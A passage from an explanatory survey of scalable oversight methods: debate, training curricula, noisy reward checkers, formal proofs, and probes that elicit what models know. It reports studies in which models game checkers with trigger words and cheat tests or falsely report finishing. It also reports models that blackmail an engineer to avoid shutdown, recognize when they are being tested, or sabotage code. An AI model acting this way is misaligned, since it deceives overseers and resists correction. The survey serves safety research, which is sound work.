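An overseer could try to map which pieces of evidence share assumptions, but some of the links will be unknown. Relying on a few key papers makes the map simpler, but somebody has to choose them, and if an AI system does, the overseer has to trust its choice. The Institute's researchers also suggest training AI systems to condense a large body of work into a few new results that people can check. They would score the results by how well another system could use them to predict the original conclusions, but nobody has yet shown that the method works.

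### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest model can use decomposition to hide a mistake. Suppose it defends a false theorem with 100 difficult lemmas, at least one of which is false. The critic may be sure that the argument fails somewhere without knowing where. To win an ordinary debate, the critic has to name a particular lemma as false, and if it guesses, it will probably pick a true one. The judge can't distinguish this from an honest argument that needs 100 difficult lemmas.

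In 2020, Beth Barnes, who was studying debate with Christiano, described this as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem had arisen unplanned in experiments. Obfuscated arguments undermine the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the critic would have to solve a problem that may be beyond any model.

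*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave an earlier answer. In its version of debate, the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works, which loses much of the efficiency of examining only the disputed part.

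Prover-estimator debate keeps that efficiency by changing the critic's job. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way until they reach a question a person can answer.

The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the theorem without finding the false lemma, by giving all 100 lemmas low enough probabilities. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know which lemma is false. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation to the prover.

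But some correct arguments lose too. Suppose all 100 lemmas are true and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If the lemmas are independent, the estimated chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though each estimate is off by one point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error in the original theorem.

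A long proof in which every lemma is essential may well be unstable. The prover would need to divide it differently, or add evidence that still supports the theorem if a few pieces are in doubt. Programmers can often provide such evidence by running many overlapping tests, but mathematicians seldom have several independent proofs of a new result. With this method, the proof-marking team would probably reject false proofs but also many correct ones.

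### What it costs compared with ordinary labelling

In the book experiment, a labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as labelling one of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 labels on small tasks.

Decomposition does not by itself make any one book quicker to supervise. Reading a passage and writing a summary of it took about six and a half minutes, so doing this for all 200 passages would take almost 22 hours, longer than reading the book and summarizing it directly. The method saved time because labellers judged a small sample of the parts and the model generalized to the rest, so decomposition still depends on this kind of generalization.

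Amplification saves expert time in a similar way. For their puzzles, Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They expect real tasks to need many more examples, since dividing a puzzle is much simpler than dividing a research problem. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

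Checking every part of a proof could take the proof-marking team longer than ordinary marking. At 16 minutes a part, a 20-part proof would take over five hours. The solutions in Pandit and colleagues' study had about half as many steps, roughly nine each. With second opinions, 1,000 hours would cover about 180 proofs. If a critic chose one part of each proof for the experts to check, the same hours would cover 3,750 proofs, or somewhat fewer allowing for time to read the critiques and learn the definitions.

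If half the proofs are sound, the budget formula and the acceptance rates in the table give the 180 careful verdicts a value of about 130 clean labels and the 3,750 quick ones a value of nearly 1,500. But the formula treats errors in the quick verdicts as random. A critic that misses an invented citation in one proof is likely to miss one in the next, and a judge trained on those verdicts will learn to accept invented citations.

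## Which difficulties to train on, and in what order

Someone has to choose which tasks a model trains on and in what order, regardless of how an overseer judges its work. Researchers call a deliberate order or mix of difficulties a curriculum. Order makes little difference in ordinary supervised training with correct labels and enough time. Difficulty matters much more in reinforcement learning, where a model may learn only from tasks it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

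### Starting with easy examples

The best-known early paper on the subject is *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Bengio and colleagues. Part of the benefit they found came from cleaner data. According to *Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (2021), they showed that it helps to remove examples that even the best possible classifier would get wrong.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested curricula by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They rated an image as easy if models that had not trained on it usually classified it correctly. They started training on a small set of images and gradually added the rest, easiest first, hardest first or in random order, and tried 180 ways of timing the additions. With clean labels and full training time, no order did significantly better than training on all the images from the start.

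Starting with easy images did help when they cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352. It also helped by a wide margin when they scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. At two of the four noise levels, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images. A wrongly labelled image looks hard because other models keep predicting a different label, so an easy-first order delays or drops it. An overseer whose hard labels are unreliable can get the same benefit, but would also drop some hard examples with correct labels.

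### Why a model needs both successes and failures

Many developers now train models to reason with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

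advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the right attempt much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

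A model that solves a problem with probability *p* produces a mixed group of eight with probability

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is 99% when *p* is one half but only 7.7% when *p* is 1% or 99%, so a problem the model almost always solves is as unproductive as one it almost never solves.

More attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one success 47% of the time. *Knapsack RL* gives more attempts to the prompts that need them within a fixed computing budget. This raised the share of useful training signal by up to 40% and math scores by 2 to 4 points on average. Giving every prompt the same number of attempts took about twice as much computing to reach those scores. An overseer with an answer key needs no extra labels for this, because it can check any number of attempts against the same stored answer.

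### Are the hardest problems the best ones?

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems to train on when the budget covers only a tenth of those available. They ran each model five times on every training problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and ranked the problems by how often the model solved them. They then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model on the easiest tenth, a middle tenth, the hardest tenth and a random tenth. The table gives the improvement in percentage points.

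| Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The easiest problems were a poor choice for the first three models because those models could already solve them. Only 3.7% of Qwen3-4B's training steps on these problems produced a mixed group, compared with 34.1% on the hardest ones. Llama-3.1-8B started out much worse at arithmetic, so it learned something even from the easiest problems, and the choice of difficulty hardly mattered.

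There is strong evidence for avoiding problems that a model has mastered, but weaker evidence for seeking out the hardest ones, since training on a random tenth of the problems came within five points of training on the hardest tenth for every model. On a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, the hardest tenth beat the random one by 4 to 15 points, but each tenth was only about 12 problems. Pikus and his co-authors also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition questions. With eight tries at each, the copy trained on the hardest problems solved six and the untrained model solved five.

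The method also relies on some of the correct answers it is meant to save an overseer from collecting. The researchers needed the answers to every problem to measure how often a model solved each one, and an overseer with a limited budget would not have all of these yet. The overseer could instead measure how much a model's attempts at each problem disagree, which requires no answers, but this would miss problems that the model gets wrong in the same way every time.

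In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training only on the easier problems gave the same accuracy as training on the full set, even on hard problems. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both make sense if the most useful problems are those the model can solve some of the time. A problem that a 14-billion-parameter model solves one time in five may be one that a much smaller model never solves, in which case the smaller model learns nothing from it.

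In both studies, "hard" meant hard for the model, and every answer in the key was supposed to be correct. The hardest tenth of GSM8K is still school arithmetic that any teacher can mark. The studies are therefore no argument for marking research proofs badly. They suggest that the proof-marking team should look for proofs that its experts can judge reliably but that the AI judge still gets wrong. (Such proofs are probably common, since difficulty for people and difficulty for models are only loosely related, as Kordi and colleagues found.)

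### Working up to problems the model cannot solve

When a model never succeeds at the tasks that matter, an overseer can start it on easier ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) divided tasks from Blocksworld, the number puzzle Countdown and MATH into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and harder tasks take more moves. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and several schedules. The table gives its accuracy on hard tasks.

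| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard tasks only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| All four levels, mixed throughout | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Fast shift toward hard tasks, wide mix | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Medium shift, narrower mix | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Steady shift over the whole run | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |

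On Blocksworld, the model learned nothing from hard tasks alone. It still couldn't solve any hard tasks when medium and easy ones were added, and it needed trivial ones as well. But training also had to move on from the easier tasks quickly. In the best schedule, medium tasks were already the most common a tenth of the way through training. Models trained on schedules that stayed longer on easy tasks solved few or no hard ones, probably because they settled into short answers and simple patterns that work only on easy tasks.

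The best schedule for Blocksworld was a poor one for Countdown. On MATH, where the model could already solve some hard problems, all the schedules that included easier tasks ended within three points of each other. For each kind of task, Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings for their main method. To choose a setting this way, an overseer would need some reliable answers to hard tasks.

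They also tried an existing method that keeps choosing tasks the model solves about half the time. The model reached only 13.8% on hard Blocksworld tasks, less than with a plain mixture of levels, even though this method should be close to ideal for producing mixed groups. A mixed group guarantees that the model learns something, but not necessarily what harder tasks require.

Another way to make a hard problem easier is to show the model part of the solution. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof once in 1,024 attempts on average. If it sees the first nine steps, it will succeed half the time, and once it has learned the last step, it can be shown only the first eight. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, a method that automates this. It reveals less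 of a problem's solution when the model's average reward is above a threshold and more when the reward is below it.

The first test of AdaBack used an artificial task with 16 linked steps, in which a model that guesses succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 rounds of training. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only the format of the answer.

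The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. For a 1-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the worked solutions, using AdaBack for the reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.2% on GSM8K and from 7.4% to 9.5% on MATH. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K. AdaBack also did not help models that quickly learned to solve nearly every training problem without it.

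AdaBack splits a problem as decomposition does, but the model always sees the whole question and has to finish the argument. By contrast, the subtasks in He and colleagues' experiment often left out how the parts fit together. But for AdaBack, someone has to supply a complete, correct solution to every hard problem. Mathematicians have these for published theorems but not for open problems.

### Models that label their own harder tasks

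A model that has learned easy tasks can often do slightly harder ones too. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the units came first. The model then answered 50,000 additions with 17 digits, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits and so on. It stayed nearly perfectly accurate up to 100 digits without being given any more correct answers.

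On harder tasks, the model's mistakes built up from round to round until accuracy collapsed, which the researchers call an error avalanche. For ordinary addition, they prevented this by discarding answers that were much shorter than the others, because wrong answers tended to leave out digits. For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters combined, the models went from five-digit multiplication to nearly perfect accuracy on nine-digit numbers.

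Lee and colleagues then added errors to the training data on purpose. Replacing answers with random numbers did less damage than changing or dropping a few digits near the end, which is the kind of mistake the models made themselves. Models also got better at repeating the wrong answers they had trained on, but they could still learn the general rule if there weren't too many wrong answers.

The method works when the next level is only slightly harder and the models' mistakes differ. Both conditions are easy to meet in arithmetic, where adding a digit makes a problem harder by a small, exact step. There is no such scale between undergraduate proofs and research proofs. AI judges trained on the same undergraduate proofs may also share mistakes, which voting would not correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns more generally that when models write their own tasks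 and rewards, the parts of the system can adapt to one another while performance by any independent measure stops improving.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Answer keys and automatic checkers are sometimes wrong, and their errors matter more on hard problems. Suppose a checker randomly passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. The table shows the effect on groups of eight attempts.

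| How often the model is right | Mixed groups, perfect checker | Mixed groups, faulty checker | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 39% | 84% |
| 10% | 57% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| 90% | 57% | 70% | 0.6% |

When a model is right 1% of the time, most of its apparent successes are wrong answers that the checker accepted. Many groups with no correct answers should give no training signal, but instead contain one false success that gets the full advantage of +2.65.

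Random errors of this kind do not necessarily spoil training. The checker rewards different wrong answers each time, so these rewards tend to cancel out, while right answers earn rewards consistently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that random errors multiply the average training signal by roughly

1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers failed).

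If both error rates are *p*, the signal keeps 1 − 2*p* of its strength, so 5% errors each way leave 90%. Random label errors narrowed the gap between judges in the budget model by the same factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model will learn more slowly as the factor falls, stop learning at zero, and get worse below zero. Experiments on programming tasks showed the predicted change at zero.

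Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise a model can tolerate in its reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. Training without noise raised the average score on new problems from 0.49 to 0.89. When they reversed the results for randomly chosen groups of attempts, the score stayed within one point of the noise-free result with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell about two points short at 30%, and fell far short at 40%. Reversing the results of only 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the models' best score by about 3.6 points. This is probably because reversing a whole group of identical results leaves them identical, whereas reversing one of them creates a false success or failure.

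These results are encouraging for the proof-marking team, because a wrong expert mark reverses the grade of every attempt in a group, so the judge's right verdicts fail and its wrong ones pass. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, while an expert's mistake stays in the data. They also tested on only 90 problems, so the true losses could be a few points larger.

A judge that answers only yes or no will be right about half the time even on a proof it can't follow, so its groups will nearly always mix right and wrong answers. The proof will seem ideally difficult even though training is rewarding lucky guesses and whatever reasoning came before them. The team could reduce this problem by rewarding the judge only when it also names the faulty step.

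Some models seem to improve even when many of their rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models could learn mathematics from incorrect rewards, but Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 that noise does hurt performance. In their experiments, using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key lowered its MATH score by 9 points, even though 16.4% of those answers turned out to be right. The Qwen models probably improved because they already had mathematical ability, which even poor rewards may be enough to elicit.

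Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones, as was also the case when models were trained to persuade human raters. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model learned to include it, and its real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. In another, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began like careful reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became little more than the words "Thought Process:". False rewards did no harm when they were too rare to be worth pursuing. They had a larger effect when the model already used the trick more often and when the trick earned more extra reward.

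Checkers tend to make different errors depending on what they test. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of differences in notation. Software tests more often make the opposite error and pass faulty programs. Errors can also cluster on hard problems. One AI checker that worked without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

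When a model is right 1% of the time, passing wrong answers is a more serious fault in a checker than rejecting right ones. For 95% of the rewarded answers to be right, even a checker that passes every right answer can pass no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers. Few human experts or AI judges are likely to be that reliable on research proofs.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof checkers can meet that standard. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each with a version for the proof checker Lean. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. It means that, over ordinary numbers, no method using polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute a matrix's permanent, a quantity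 defined much like its determinant. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

Experts could take a long time to referee a proof like this in prose, whereas Lean checks the formal version automatically. Writing the proof in Lean therefore makes it easy for overseers to judge, even though the problem remains just as hard to solve.

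People still have to check what a proof proves because, as Gupta and Joshi stress, Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Experts can check the statement and definitions of a single famous theorem line by line, but training a model takes thousands of statements, and many of these are faulty. An audit of five collections of formal problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. In a system that translated answers into formal language before trying to prove them, about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. A model trained on such problems could learn to look for badly written statements, since these are the easiest way to earn a reward.

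A perfect checker also won't make successes more common. If a model never proves a research theorem, Lean will reject every attempt and the model will learn nothing. Before the model can learn from harder theorems, developers still have to find ones it can sometimes prove, or show it part of a known proof.

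## Tasks that no human can check

Nobody can yet tell in advance whether a new AI system will stay honest after its release. On a question like this, an overseer has no trustworthy labels for training or testing. The overseer could train a model on easy tasks and rely on it to generalize to hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization, or use unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what the model already knows without labels. Researchers can test both methods only on tasks whose answers they know, by hiding the answers during training and then using them to score the results.

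### Labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label their own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model could predict from one another.

Suppose the data contain two pairs of claims. The first pair is "lying is more harmless than honesty" and the reverse. The second is "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and the reverse. A simple rule forbids labelling both claims in a pair as true. If the model labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, both labels fit the concept of harmlessness it learned in pretraining, and each makes the other more predictable. Labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless also follows the rule, but this set scores lower because no familiar concept connects the two labels.

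The score for a set of labels is

*α* × Σ log P(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *α* sets how much predictability counts. A thousand yes-or-no examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. The search therefore starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it, which helps it recover from a bad start.

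The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

| Task | Correct labels | One person's label per example | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school arithmetic | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

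The last task is the closest to supervising a model more capable than its overseers, because five human annotators got only 60% of the test examples right. ICM labels worked better than correct labels with the same number of random errors added, so the models' tolerance of random label errors doesn't fully explain the result.

Wen and his co-authors then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. A reward model that Anthropic used in production scored both assistants, so the result shows that they were about equally good by that measure.

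ICM can't teach a model what its overseers want if the model has no way of knowing it. To show this, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore still want people to write down the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

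*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It proves that a model can improve by making its behaviour more coherent if pretraining has already given it a good approximation of the process that generates the data. It offers only a conjecture for training with no labels at all. This is encouraging for research proofs that use standard kinds of argument, which a model has read many times, and less so for proofs that use new ones. A model will also have learned what published proofs look like, and labels based on whether a proof looks professional could be just as coherent as labels based on whether it is valid.

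### Finding what a model knows but does not say

A model may give a wrong answer even when it represents the right one internally, perhaps because its training rewarded it for repeating its overseers' mistakes. An overseer can then try to read the right answer from the model's activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to give wrong answers in certain circumstances. A model answered correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and followed a plausible but mistaken rule if the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the name was Bob, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 tasks, for a total of 96 quirky models.

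The probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of an overseer who can confirm that a model is truthful on easy tasks but has to judge it on hard ones, where it may not be truthful.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes that had learned Bob's answers averaged 0.53 on the hard questions, while probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.87 when Alice's name was in the prompt. The best method trained on easy questions recovered 75% of this gap, which works out to about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

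The same method recovered 92% of the gap on one sentiment task but only 40% on science questions. Knowing which examples to trust helped even an unsupervised probe, which does not learn from their labels. The probe recovered 54% of the gap on average when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from a mixture of everything, including Bob's hard questions.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to flag activations unlike those a model produces on Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An overseer can use a detector like this to decide when to distrust the model's answer, but not to find the right answer.

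These results show that a probe can recover knowledge a model has but doesn't use in its answers, though not that a model has such knowledge about questions nobody can answer. The researchers also created the false answers themselves, using a name in the prompt to trigger them. Probes may work less well on a model that misleads people for its own reasons.

Interest in these methods has grown as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more.

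### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had been too easy. In those tests, truth was usually the most noticeable difference between examples, the training data contained similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question had an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test several unsupervised methods, as well as a probe trained on very easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

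They first added distractions to arithmetic problems that each had one right and one wrong solution. In one version, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think agreement with a person is a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or tense.

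The problem was worse when a dataset contained two meaningful patterns. The researchers asked whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct. With one exception, the methods' answers corresponded more closely to whether a statement was left-wing than to whether it was true. When the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

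The second test was to detect malicious ten-step sequences of computer commands, which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. No method trained on these sequences scored above 0.75. The easy-trained probe never used them, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion, where an unsupervised probe scored 0.75 with balanced data.

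Remarkably, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers could recognize malicious commands, but its AUROC of 0.87 may still be too low for a security check. Suppose that scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and that an overseer can investigate 1% of the safe sequences. The overseer would then catch about 23% of attacks at an AUROC of 0.87, and about 4% at 0.67.

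(An unbalanced training set did not always hurt. On arithmetic, two unsupervised probes did at least as well when every solution in their training data was wrong, which surprised the researchers. They did much worse when every solution was right.)

The third test mixed arithmetic with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and give the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured this as

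½ × variance of the arithmetic scores / variance of all the scores.

The result approaches 100% when nearly all of the spread comes from the arithmetic, and is 50% when a method scores the two kinds of claim alike. The result was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-trained method, even though some ranked arithmetic solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. An overseer therefore could not use these confidence scores to tell which questions were beyond the model. For the proof-marking team, this means a judge might be as confident about an argument it can't assess as about a routine one.

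Combining unsupervised methods with easy labels, or averaging many probes, sometimes helped, but not reliably. The study did not cover methods that fine-tune the model, and it replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. Its models also had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models that reason at length may do better, but an overseer would need correct labels to find out. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method could fail without anyone knowing until it caused a disaster, for example if a company relied on it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice.

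No model in these experiments was deliberately trying to defeat the method. Leike has argued that good elicitation would help even then. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than getting away with it, a monitor that uses all of its ability should catch a model of similar size. This is plausible, but the overseer would still need to know that the monitor was using all of its ability.

### Does honesty carry over from easy tasks?

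A method could draw out all of a model's skill and still produce a model that uses it badly. The hope that scalable oversight can prevent this depends on roughly eight premises:

1. The most natural extension of honest and helpful behaviour on easy tasks is honest and helpful behaviour on hard ones.
2. Training on easy tasks is nevertheless too little to produce that behaviour on hard ones.
3. Reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much.
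4. Unreliable labels for hard tasks are affordable.
5. Training on unreliable labels brings out most of the ability that reliable labels would.
6. The most natural extension of scoring well on unreliable labels is pleasing the grader.
7. ICM also brings out most of the ability that reliable labels would.
8. ICM extends a model's behaviour in the most natural way.

If all of these are true, developers should use reliable labels on easy tasks to make a model honest, and use ICM to bring out its ability on hard tasks. Unreliable labels could bring out the same ability, but they would also teach the model to please its grader.

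The argument depends on what "natural" means. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* suggests a precise meaning, though it does not discuss these premises. It uses the pretrained model to measure simplicity, so the simplest set of behaviours is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as a whole. Whether honesty extends naturally to hard tasks then depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data included many stories in which an AI behaves well until it gains power, the model may not assign a high probability to an AI that is honest on easy tasks staying honest on hard ones.

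*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that such expectations matter. In fictional tests, models from the Claude 4 family had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary conversation without software tools, and that when the models worked as agents with tools, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail. In one experiment, training on such stories and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

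Good behaviour in conversation had therefore not carried over by itself, but developers could make it carry over better. The researchers also compared several sets of training examples on three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
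| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with careful ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with careful reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice was the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to help. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its principles better, the rate rose to 19%. An overseer may therefore gain more from a few excellent answers to easy questions than from many examples of the situation it is worried about.

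Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, it almost never resorted to blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

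These experiments support the first premise only up to a point, because although the training and test settings differed, people can easily tell that blackmail is wrong in both. Tasks beyond a model's ability give some evidence about difficulty itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* reports that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Both 2026 models usually behave well on ordinary work. But their developers also used a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the models could have been dishonest because they learned to please graders, rather than because their honesty failed to carry over to these tasks.

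Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives recent examples of misaligned behaviour in several developers' models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a success. AI agents looked for ways to train away ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public tests can already measure them,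 so the agents had a reliable signal that an overseer lacks on the hardest tasks.

The premise that unreliable labels lead a model to please its grader is more plausible for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning on fixed labels. Models trained on a weak overseer's fixed labels often outperformed the overseer, whereas long reinforcement learning made o3 focus more on its grader. Kutasov and his co-authors do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards when its training encourages this.

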